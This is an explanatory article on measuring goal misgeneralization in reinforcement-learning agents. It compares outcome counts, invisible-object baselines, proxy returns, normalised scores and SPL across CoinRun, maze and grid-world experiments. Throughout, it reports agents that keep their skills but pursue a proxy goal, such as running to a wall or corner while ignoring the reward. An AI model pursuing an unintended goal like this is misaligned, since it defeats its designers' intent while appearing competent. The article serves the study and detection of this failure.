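# Measuring retained competence separately from goal pursuit under distribution shift

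## Why a low score does not show what went wrong

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. In a capability failure, the skills themselves stop working. Both produce a low score on the intended task, so an experimenter has to measure something besides the score to tell which one occurred.

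The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks by international experts, lists goal misgeneralization among the ways a model can acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Its example is an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The report defines goal misgeneralization as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data. This definition is rather loose, because it would also fit an agent that had merely memorised a string of button presses. Unlike the coin-collecting agent, which could still navigate, that agent would have no skill left to misuse.

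Most of the early experiments come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it picks an action from what it observes. The *reward* is the number it receives after each action, and the *return* is the total it collects in an episode, meaning one run from start to finish. Researchers often discount the return, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in a layout $\theta$, which can be written out as

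$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right],\qquad r_t=R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the game at that step, $a_t$ is the action, $R$ is the reward function, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives at step 32 adds about 0.72 to the return. The superscript $R$ shows which reward function is used to compute the return. The formula works for either "reach the cheese" or "reach the corner", so the same run has a return under each.

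A *level* is one generated layout of an environment, such as a single maze. Researchers usually have a program generate levels with new walls and obstacles each time, because an agent trained on only one maze can memorize a sequence of moves without learning how to solve mazes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained most of their agents on 100,000 such levels. A *distribution shift* is a change between the situations a system met in training and those it meets in testing. In these games, it usually means that a kind of level that was rare or absent in training becomes common.

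### Three ways to score zero

In an invented maze game, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese and nothing otherwise. The program draws new walls for every training level but always puts the cheese in the top right corner, and after enough training the mouse reaches it nearly every time. The experimenters then put the cheese somewhere else, allow 200 moves, and test three mice, each from a separate training run.

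One mouse gets stuck near the start and pushes against a wall until time runs out. Another wanders back through corridors it has already tried. A third goes straight to the top right corner in 32 moves, without a wrong turn, and stays there even though there is no cheese in that corner.

All three score zero. Only the mouse in the corner shows any sign of retained skill, since it is hard to take a shortest route through unfamiliar walls without some ability to get through mazes. One short run through an easy maze could be luck, but it suggests that "go to the corner" has replaced "go to the cheese". If so, the corner is a *proxy goal*, one that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour after the shift. A level where the two goals call for different behaviour is a *distinguishing level*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formally define a level as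 distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best return on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount $C$.

A good training score would not have revealed this failure. Suppose the cheese had been away from the corner in one training maze out of a thousand, and returns run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.001 in average return, which is well within the normal shortfall of any real training process. Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for this kind of failure: training varied enough to build robust skills, and a proxy that tracks the reward in training but diverges from it later. They consider both conditions weak enough that almost any complex task meets them. Their maze experiment was similar to this invented one, and their agent behaved like the third mouse.

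Both failures can occur in a single agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot round every obstacle and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its past rewards. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent's much lower score suggests that it was competently pursuing the wrong goal, because an agent rarely does far worse than chance by accident. In the maze, the score cannot go below zero, so a low score does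 not provide this clue.

The two failures also call for different repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts each action's outcome and one that estimates the reward that outcome will bring. Better predictions should help a mouse that keeps hitting walls. But if the reward estimate is biased towards the corner, better predictions only get the mouse there more efficiently, so an engineer who misread the failure could make it worse.

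### Where the distinction came from

The distinction predates the experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit it to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 separated "benign" failures, where a system cannot cope with a novel situation, from "malign" ones, where it capably pursues an unintended objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how a system's capabilities could generalize while its objective does not. Its example is also a maze, in which every door is red during training. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards until the doors are blue and other objects are red.

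Researchers normally treat robustness, meaning how well a system holds up in new conditions, as one quantity. In *2-D Robustness*, a short note that grew out of the same project, Mikulik (2019) proposed two axes instead, roughly capabilities and alignment. Mikulik pointed out that more robustness is then not always better, because one might prefer that some systems become totally confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue the wrong objective.

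### Two working criteria

The experimental papers needed something more definite, and they settled on criteria that differ slightly. For Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little after the shift although its behaviour is still skilful, the reason being that this behaviour seems to serve some other reward function. Their formal version has two parts. The test reward must be low, and on average over the policy's runs the inequality

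$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$$

must hold. Here $\tau$ is the run, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is its probability on the supposition that something goal-directed produced it, and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ is its probability on the supposition that a "device" did, a policy that links observations to actions with no goal behind them. The goal "be in the corner" accounts for every move of the third mouse. For the mouse at the wall, a reflex that always pushes in one direction does the job just as well.

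Shah and colleagues also require that, after the shift, the system has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits some other goal and not the intended one. If the system could not have pursued the intended goal, they call the result a capability failure, even if its behaviour looked purposeful.

The two criteria can give different verdicts on the third mouse. The cheese never moved in training, so the mouse never needed to know what cheese looks like. Suppose its network cannot tell cheese from floor. The mouse still walks briskly to the corner and gets a low reward, which is goal misgeneralization by the criterion of Langosco and colleagues. Their introduction includes such a case, an agent that "might not recognize the coin" in its new position and competently navigates to the wrong place. By the criterion of Shah and colleagues, it looks like a capability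 failure, because the mouse cannot fetch cheese without being able to find it. Now suppose instead that the mouse makes exactly the same moves, but its network can recognize the cheese it walks past. Both criteria then classify the failure as goal misgeneralization.

The extent of the disagreement depends on how capability is defined. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a system as capable of a task if quick tuning gets it to perform the task, so a mouse that learned to spot cheese from a handful of examples would count as capable. Their criterion seems better for someone who has to repair the agent, because an agent that can't recognize cheese needs different training from one that recognizes it but doesn't pursue it. The criterion also takes more work to apply, because the experimenter has to find out what the agent could have done, and watching the run isn't enough to show that.

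### What an example has to show

Shah and colleagues also set three requirements for their own examples, and each of them commits an experimenter to a measurement.

*Misgeneralization* means that the model behaves well in the training setting and then badly in the new one, with no further learning in between. This takes two numbers, the return on the intended goal before the shift and the return after it. The earlier number rules out an agent that never learned the task. The later one needs a yardstick, and the natural choice is *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the return obtained:

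$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

If the walls completely seal off the cheese, no mouse can score above zero. The regret is then also zero, so the level provides no evidence of failure.

*Robust capabilities* means that the model clearly retains capabilities in the new setting despite the bad behaviour. To show this, an experimenter has to name the skills and measure them in both the training setting and the new one. In the maze, the experimenter might count how often the mouse hits a wall or how many dead ends it enters, and compare these with the same counts on training levels. This requirement is weaker than the condition Shah and colleagues add in their criterion. A mouse can keep all its skill at navigating corridors and still be unable to find cheese, so a demonstration can meet the requirement without showing whether the agent was capable of the intended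 task.

*Attributable goal* means that there is some non-trivial task on which the model achieves a near-optimal score in the new setting. To show this, the experimenter has to write the suspected proxy goal as a reward function, compute the return the run would have earned under it, and compare that with the best possible return under the same function. An impression that the mouse was heading for the corner is not enough. Discounting helps because it reduces the return for reaching the corner late. If the wandering mouse happens to pass through the corner at step 180, its discounted return is about 0.16 (again with $\gamma = 0.99$), compared with 0.72 for the mouse that got there at step 32. Without discounting, both would earn 1.

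### Competence at what?

An experimenter can compute the return under the proxy goal only after guessing that the mouse might be heading for the corner. Counting wall hits and dead ends doesn't require that guess, but they are mistakes only if the mouse is heading somewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper on getting AI systems to report honestly what they believe, defines goal misgeneralization in a way that makes this dependence on a goal explicit. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is robustly capable in training with respect to the training objective $U$, and if in new conditions it is robustly capable with respect to some other objective $\tilde{U}$ while doing very badly on $U$. The definition describes capability only with respect to an objective, so it does not include a notion of skill independent of any goal.

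An experimenter can consider too few goals or too many. If the third mouse is scored only on cheese, it gets a zero, and its route makes no sense as a search for cheese, much like the route of the mouse that wandered. If the experimenter proposes the corner as the goal, the same run is nearly perfect. A finding of lost skill based on such scores therefore depends on which goals the experimenter tried. But if every goal is allowed, nothing counts as incompetent. Hubinger and colleagues observe that any system, even a brick or a bottle cap, arguably has a "behavioral objective", an objective its behaviour appears to optimize. One can always write a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the system does. Under that reward the mouse at the wall performs perfectly, which is why the requirement of an attributable goal needs the word "non-trivial".

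The single-number view of robustness has a clear metric, the difference between performance on the designers' objective before and after the shift. Mikulik acknowledges in *2-D Robustness* that there is not yet an obvious way to measure its two axes. In a comment under the note, a reader signing as William_S suggested inferring a reward function from what the system does after the shift, training a fresh system until it does equally well on that reward, and counting the training steps. The count would reflect how much skill the behaviour contains, since a fresh mouse would learn to push at a wall almost at once but would have to learn to get through mazes to match the mouse in the corner. However, the procedure starts with a guess at the goal, and if that guess is wrong, the count measures the difficulty of some other task.

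## Counting where the agent ends up

The simplest way to test a guess about an agent's goal is to move the rewarded object, let the agent play many new levels, and sort the runs by how they end. If the agent keeps safely reaching the object's old location, its skills have probably survived and its goal is probably wrong. If it keeps dying on the way, it has more likely lost its skills. The experimenter doesn't have to look inside the network or judge individual moves. The main difficulty is that two runs can end in the same place for different reasons.

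### Moving the coin

The coin-collecting agent plays CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level, and the coin lies at the far right, behind stationary and moving obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game and made the coin the only source of reward. A level ends when the character takes the coin or dies by hitting an obstacle, or after 1,000 steps.

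Koch, Langosco and colleagues first ran the experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of the paper that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022 with further measurements. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right. Then they tested it on newly generated levels with the coin at a random, reachable spot. The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but it often missed it and carried on to the right-hand end.

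Reaching the end does not finish a level, so the agent stays there. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and show their agent jumping up and down against the right wall, with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues published videos of their own replication, in which the agent dodges monsters, reaches the end and earns nothing before time runs out. They label these videos as cherry-picked and also link to randomly selected ones.

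Koch and colleagues count two kinds of failure. In a "failure of capability", the agent dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In a "failure of objective", it misses the coin but reaches the end. A run in which the agent takes the coin counts as neither, even if the agent only ran into it on the way to somewhere else. Such a run reveals little about where the agent was heading, because taking the coin ends the level.

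The first category is for agents that really have broken down. Langosco and colleagues gave an example from the same game in a talk about their paper. When they changed the contrast of the image the agent receives, its skills failed to carry over. Moving the coin leaves the pits and monsters unchanged, so there is less reason to expect a breakdown.

However, the 2022 version measures the two failures on different levels. It takes the rate of capability failure from levels of the training kind, with the coin at the end, and the rate of misgeneralization from the shifted levels. The first rate shows that the agent could play the game before the shift, but not how often it died or got stuck afterward, which is half of what the requirement of robust capabilities covers. If 40% of shifted runs end at the wall without the coin, the other 60% could have ended with the coin or in death, and a reader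 can't tell how many there are of each.

This matters for the experiment's best-known result, which is about variety in training. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random position 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the time. At 2%, the rate of misgeneralization on shifted levels was already down to about a third of its original value. They infer that the agents were learning to pursue the coin, which is the natural reading, though more deaths on the way to the wall would also lower the count. In the 2021 version, which counted both kinds of failure on shifted levels, capability failures became more frequent as the coin's position became more varied.

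The replication by Shah and colleagues avoids this ambiguity, because it reports the average reward, which only coins can raise. They trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, in steps of 10%, so that in about two-thirds of training levels it lay a little short of the end. That agent then collected coins wherever they were. A modest amount of variety does seem to change the goal, at least in this game. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues later varied the share of such levels in a rebuilt version of the corner maze.)

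Sorting by outcome can also misclassify a failure caused by the wrong goal as a lack of skill. Armstrong and colleagues describe a level in which their agent stays on the left because of some monsters. A second agent, retrained to seek the coin, jumps straight to it and wins before the monsters get near. Under Koch and colleagues' definitions, the first agent's run is a capability failure because the agent got stuck. But getting past the monsters to the wall is harder than getting to the coin, so an agent with the same skills and the intended goal might well have succeeded.

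Arriving at the wall also doesn't show which proxy goal the agent has. "Reach the wall" and "keep moving right" both lead to the same spot, so Langosco and colleagues had to let the agent pass through the wall to distinguish the two goals.

### Hitting the coin by accident

An agent that isn't pursuing coins will still collect some by running right. An experimenter therefore has to know how many coins the agent collected by accident before drawing conclusions from the total.

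One way to find out whether the coin attracts the agent is to make the coin invisible. The coin stays in the level, and touching it still counts, but the agent's input image doesn't show it, so the agent can only collect it by accident. An agent that is indifferent to the coin should collect it equally often whether or not it is visible, while an agent attracted to the coin should collect it more often when it is visible. This is a good baseline because the same trained network plays both versions, so its skill at jumping and dodging stays fixed.

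The two groups that ran this test got different results. Langosco and colleagues found less misgeneralization than the baseline predicts. Their agent missed the coin and ended at the wall less often than it would have if it could not see the coin. So the coin somewhat attracted the agent, or at least altered its path, and saying that this agent ignored the coin is slightly exaggerated. Shah and colleagues found nearly identical rewards with the coin visible and invisible. They conclude that their agent got coins by running into them by chance on the way to the end.

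They trained the agent ten times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training) and tested the best-performing agent from each run on 1,000 episodes. They used a different training algorithm from Langosco and colleagues, a network with memory, and nearly 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement. Equal averages could also hide some sensitivity to the coin, if seeing it draws the agent in on some levels and leads it into trouble on others. Comparing the two versions level by level would show whether this happens.

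Armstrong and colleagues used a cruder baseline. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 shifted levels, while a simple program that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down collected it 55.50% of the time. The gap is probably not luck, because with so many levels the standard error of such a rate is only about 0.2 percentage points. But it could still have nothing to do with wanting coins, since Armstrong and colleagues find it plausible that the trained agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

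A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose an agent deliberately fetches the coin in a fraction $q$ of levels, and in the rest hits it by accident at rate $h$. Its overall rate of collection is then $p = q + (1-q)h$, which gives

$$q=\frac{p-h}{1-h}$$

With $p = 0.5913$ and $h = 0.5550$, the agent would be fetching the coin on purpose in about 8% of levels. But a skilled agent that ignores coins survives longer than the random program, so it runs into more of them by accident. If its accident rate were 59%, $q$ would drop to about 0.3%. The invisible coin is a better test because the random program differs from the trained agent in both skill and goal, so comparing them can't show which difference produced the extra coins.

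The score of an agent with the right goal is also a useful comparison. Armstrong and colleagues retrained an agent to seek the coin after a human had picked the correct goal from two candidates, and it collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. That is only about 16 percentage points above the random program, so 59% is near the bottom of the range between them. Raw rates from different papers are not comparable either. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one in the 2022 paper, and that one of that paper's authors confirmed the two groups had used different baselines.

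An agent that does equally well with and without a visible coin may be unable to detect the coin, in which case it is misleading to call the agent indifferent to it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help, and their investigation suggests that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. Langosco and colleagues found a small difference between the two conditions for their agent, which suggests that its network does register the coin, since a policy can't respond to something that has no effect on the network. But they also found that the coin made no discernible difference to the network's estimate of future reward.

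### The cheese in the corner

Koch and colleagues trained and tested a real agent in much the same way as the invented mouse that went to the empty corner.

The later version of the experiment varied how close to the corner the cheese had to be during training. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes how Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks on a grid of up to 25 by 25 squares. The cheese was always in the top right square for the first network, anywhere in the top right 2 by 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 by 15. As the region grows, heading for the exact corner becomes a worse way to find cheese, and learning what cheese looks like helps the agent more.

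Mini and colleagues tested these networks themselves. The first two did not pursue cheese outside the corner area, but the fifth, which they studied most closely, often did. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and excluded those in which the cheese lay on the way to the corner, since the agent did not have to choose between the two. They also excluded mazes with the cheese inside the top right 5 by 5 squares. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

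That number is surprising for a standard example of goal misgeneralization. Reaching the cheese by accident doesn't explain it well, because these mazes have no loops. Once the routes to the cheese and the corner have split, an agent heading straight for the corner cannot run into the cheese. This agent seems to have pursued the cheese in most mazes and something else in the others, so how often it misgeneralizes depends on the mazes in the test. It went for the cheese more often when the cheese was close by, so an experimenter who placed the cheese further away would report a higher failure rate for the same network.

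Throwing out nearly half the mazes was the right decision. A maze with the cheese on the way to the corner is not a distinguishing level, and keeping such mazes would have raised the success rate. But the 71.4% applies only to mazes that force a choice between the cheese and the corner, so we can infer little from it about how often the agent would get randomly placed cheese.

The remaining 28.6% include runs in which the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner, and one of their illustrations shows it stopping short of the corner. In an online write-up of the same project, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers admit that they had expected a corner goal and a cheese goal and at first wrote off other behaviour as "exceptions". They later decided that the agent's goals were richer than those two. Counting only two outcomes encourages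 this mistake, because any run that fits neither looks like noise.

### The yellow gem and the red line

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the proxy goal is a place. Koch and colleagues suspected that the networks favoured it because "move as far right as possible" is a simple rule for choosing actions. In a second maze experiment, they removed this shortcut by placing the rewarded object at random during training. At test, they split two of its visible features between two objects. In the 2021 version, they trained the agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. The agent went to the star, except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

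In the 2022 version, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem, which matched in colour but not in shape, in 89% of 102 runs. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 83% to 95%, so the preference is clear enough. Langosco and colleagues excluded some episodes from the count of 102. This can be reasonable when measuring a preference, because a run in which the agent gets stuck and reaches neither object doesn't show which one it prefers. But a percentage that leaves out such runs would overstate the agent's competence.

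The 89% result is also a failure only if the designer wanted lines, and would be a success if the designer wanted yellow things. The training reward does not distinguish between these two goals.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more serious problem, which is that small objects can disappear when the game shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, a line vanished about half the time and a gem about 20% of the time. If the two were independent, the agent would have been able to see both objects in only about 40% of mazes. In many of the other mazes, it was heading for the only object it could see or searching for one it couldn't, so it was not choosing between colour and shape.

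Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible and no dead end forced the agent to cross one object to reach the other. As in the original result, most of the 100 agents, trained identically except for the random seed, strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several had no preference, though they were just as competent. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line. They attribute most of this to the colour channel each agent happened to rely on in training. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that had learned to look for green would pursue a green line as readily as a yellow one. If so, one pair of objects is not enough to conclude that the agent prefers colour to shape.

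They also measured how often an agent reached an object by accident, using the same method as in CoinRun. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time. An agent with a complete preference for one object would therefore reach it first in only about 80% of runs in their maze, so they used 80% as the benchmark for full preference. The original experiment has no such benchmark for its 89%, and the figure from the small maze does not apply to larger ones.

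Tests across many training runs have since become more common. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 environments unlike those in training. Testing at that scale makes it possible to distinguish behavior that a training method tends to produce from behavior peculiar to one agent.

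### Arriving late

An agent that reaches the wall in CoinRun has survived the obstacles, but how much skill that took depends on the level. Armstrong and colleagues' random program had learned nothing about monsters or lava, yet it survived long enough to hit the coin in more than half of the levels. Many of those levels must have been easy, at least as far as the coin. A trained agent's safe arrival is better evidence of skill on levels where a random program usually dies, and a total over all levels mixes these with the easy ones.

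The small maze is an extreme case because even an agent moving at random usually reached one of the objects before time ran out. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this agent needed 96 steps on average, while a trained agent needed 4. Counting arrivals would make the two agents look about equally competent, so the researchers recorded both the length of each episode and the object the agent chose. This gave every agent one number for preference and another for skill.

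Average length can also mislead, as they point out. An agent that solves more than half of the levels perfectly and gets stuck in the rest could have a median of 4 steps but a mean of 200, which is worse than random movement. They rarely saw this in practice. When it does happen, neither the mean nor the median alone describes the agent well, and the experimenter has to go back to the individual runs.

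## Scoring one run against two goals

An agent that reaches the wrong place in 22 steps has probably shown more skill than one that takes 80, but counting only arrivals gives them the same score. A graded score distinguishes them, and the experimenter can compute it twice from the same recording, once for the intended goal and once for the suspected proxy.

Suppose $\tilde{R}$ is a reward function for the proxy goal, such as a reward of 1 for reaching the corner. The *proxy return*, $V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta)$, is the ordinary return with $\tilde{R}$ in place of $R$. The experimenter uses $\tilde{R}$ only to score the runs afterwards, not to train the agent. Regret under $\tilde{R}$, written $G^{\tilde{R}}$, is defined in the same way. An agent with a large regret for the cheese and a small one for the corner looks like an example of goal misgeneralization. If both are large, the agent may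 have lost its skills, or it may be pursuing a goal the experimenter hasn't thought of.

### Fixing a zero and a one

A raw return is hard to interpret by itself. In the maze game of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, reaching the right object gives a reward of 1, every other step gives −0.1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. An agent that arrives in 22 steps has an undiscounted return of −1.1. If the shortest route takes 20 steps, that is close to the best possible return of −0.9, whereas an agent that never arrives gets −20.

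The usual solution is to fix two reference points, the return of a policy that acts at random and the return of an optimal one:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{V_{\text{agent}}-V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{optimal}}-V_{\text{random}}}$$

A random policy scores 0, an optimal one scores 1, and one worse than random scores below 0. The returns of the evaluated, random and optimal policies all have to use the same reward function and the same levels. The score equals $1 - \text{regret}/(V_{\text{optimal}}-V_{\text{random}})$, so it is a rescaled form of regret.

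Research on video games shows how much a normalized score depends on the reference scores. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which made old Atari games into a test bed for learning agents, considered dividing each score by that of a random agent. A random agent scores close to 0 in the game Freeway, so this turned ordinary scores of 10 to 20 into thousands. Later papers often put a random player at 0 and a human at 1, or 100%, but the human they use is not especially good. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the human world records on this scale and got a median of about 4,400%. When there is no suitable human, another program can provide the reference. For simulated robot control, *ANO* (2026) uses the scores of an existing learning algorithm as the expert level. A small maze allows a much better reference because a computer can find the shortest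 path, which makes a score of 1 a true optimum.

After a distribution shift, the experimenter also has to measure the reference scores again. If the shift makes a game harder for everyone, the agent's score falls even though it has lost no skill. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tested agents on altered Atari games but kept the human scores from the original games, on the assumption that the changes made little difference to the difficulty. The paper acknowledges that the correct way would be to test humans on the altered games.

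Besides a random policy's return, another sensible zero point is the return when no agent is deployed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose this baseline in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, where they argue that comparison with the optimum cannot separate a merely suboptimal outcome from a harmful one. A mouse that sits in the corner earns the same return as having no mouse. The agent that followed a bot through coloured spheres in the wrong order did worse than if it had stood still. Both have large regret, but only the agent that followed the bot did harm by this standard.

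### Scoring the route

Robotics researchers have a score that combines arrival with the length of the route. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended it as the main measure for robots and simulated agents that have to find their way to a place or an object. They call it success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\text{SPL}=\frac{S_1e_1+S_2e_2+\dots+S_Ne_N}{N},\qquad e_i=\frac{\ell_i}{\max(\ell_i,p_i)}$$

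Here $N$ is the number of runs, and $S_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The efficiency $e_i$ compares $\ell_i$, the length of the shortest path to the goal, with $p_i$, the length of the path the agent took. The SPL is 0.5 if half the runs succeed and each of those takes the shortest possible route, but it is also 0.5 if all the runs succeed and every route is twice as long as necessary.

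SPL can be computed for any destination, including one the designers didn't intend. In the invented maze, suppose the corner is 20 steps from the start and the mouse gets there in 22 without reaching the cheese. Its SPL is 20/22, or 0.91, for the corner and 0 for the cheese. A mouse that wanders into the corner after 80 steps scores 0.25 for the corner. The table compares SPL with the discounted proxy return, in which a reward on the last of $d$ steps is worth $\gamma^{d-1}$.

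| Steps to the corner | SPL for the corner | Proxy return, $\gamma=0.99$ | Proxy return, $\gamma=0.999$ | SPL for the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0 |
| never arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.999, the wandering mouse earns almost as high a proxy return as the direct one. An experimenter who wants that return to reflect route-finding skill therefore has to check the discount factor first.

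Whether an SPL of 0.91 is good depends on the maze. Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good score in reasonably complex, unseen environments, and suggested calibrating the scale with human subjects. For diagnosing goal misgeneralization, the agent's own earlier score seems a better baseline. If the mouse's SPL was 0.93 for reaching the cheese on ordinary levels and is 0.91 for reaching the corner after the cheese moves, it has kept nearly all of its ability to navigate mazes.

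The comparison works only if the routes are similar in length. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) warn in *ObjectNav Revisited* against comparing SPL between sets of levels whose shortest paths differ a lot, because a short path leaves little room for error. Two wasted steps lower SPL by 0.09 on a 20-step route and by 0.33 on a 4-step route. Route length is easy to control in the corner maze because the mouse's destination is the corner in both conditions. The experimenter can keep the walls and the starting square the same and move only the cheese.

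Batra and colleagues also note that a run that stops just short of the goal scores 0, the same as one that never leaves the start, and that SPL ignores turning on the spot. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that SPL ignores pausing too. If $p_i$ measures distance, a mouse could push against a wall for 50 steps, then walk straight to the corner and get a perfect score. Counting steps instead fixes this in a maze, but would be a mistake in a game with moving monsters, where waiting for one to pass may be skilful.

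The score also depends on what counts as arriving. Anderson and colleagues wanted agents to signal that they had finished, because an agent "must not merely stumble upon the goal". Some researchers also report a more lenient measure. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) describes an "oracle" success rate, which counts a run as successful if the agent comes close enough to the goal at any moment. The mouse has no way to signal, since in training the game ended when it got the cheese. The nearest substitute is whether it stays in the corner. A mouse that settles there, as the CoinRun agent settled at its wall, is stronger evidence for a corner goal than one that passes through.

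### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used both return and proxy return in three games, each on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. An agent cannot learn to give up the proxy by training on such a level.

In *Cheese in the Corner*, the cheese is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and can be anywhere in distinguishing levels. The proxy reward is 1 for the mouse's first visit to the corner. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese is on a dish in non-distinguishing levels and apart from it in distinguishing levels. The proxy reward is 1 for reaching the dish, and the episode ends when the mouse touches either object. The mouse's input is a stack of grids that includes one for the cheese and six identical ones for the dish, repeated to bias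 the network towards the wrong goal. *Keys and Chests* is more complicated because the proxy is a means to the intended goal.

The researchers trained agents on a mix of the two kinds of level, with distinguishing levels making up between one in 100,000 and one in ten. Extra runs used either no distinguishing levels or only distinguishing levels. They trained most agents for 200 million steps and then tested them on 256 distinguishing levels. With standard training, which samples levels at fixed rates, agents in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests misgeneralized unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

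A theorem in the paper helps explain why rare levels have so little effect. Let returns run from 0 to 1, and suppose training reliably gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return but no closer. If the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than $\varepsilon$, training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee this outcome, and it doesn't predict the 10% or 1% figures.

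Those thresholds also depend on the details of the set-up, so neither percentage is a safe guide to another system. When the input showed the dish once instead of six times, standard training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Longer training also helped a little. With one distinguishing level in a thousand, agents in the dish game gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. With even fewer such levels, 1.5 billion steps were not enough to match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

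A low return on the 256 test levels could still mean that the agents had lost their skills, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured two other returns. The return on 256 ordinary levels was high in both cheese games whatever the training mix, which rules out the possibility that the agents never learned to play. The proxy return on distinguishing levels was high where the intended return was low. This second measurement is more informative because it comes from the kind of level on which the agents failed. Langosco and colleagues had measured capability failures in CoinRun only on levels like those used in training.

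Together the two results make a good case for goal misgeneralization, but they are averages, which can hide what happened in single runs. This hardly matters in the dish game, where touching either object ends the episode, so no run can score on both when the cheese and the dish are apart. But in the corner game, a mouse can earn both rewards by visiting the corner and then fetching the cheese. Sorting each run by both scores would show how often this happened.

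The proxy returns also barely reflect how direct the agents' routes were. The discount factor was 0.999 and an episode lasted at most 128 steps, so a mouse that reached the corner on the last step would still earn 0.88. The proxy return is therefore close to an arrival rate. SPL for the corner, computed from the same runs, would measure directness.

An intermediate return is ambiguous too. The researchers tested individual trained agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents had "blind spots", cheese positions where they failed to collect it. An average of 0.5 may therefore come from an agent that reliably fetches the cheese in half of the positions and ignores it in the rest.

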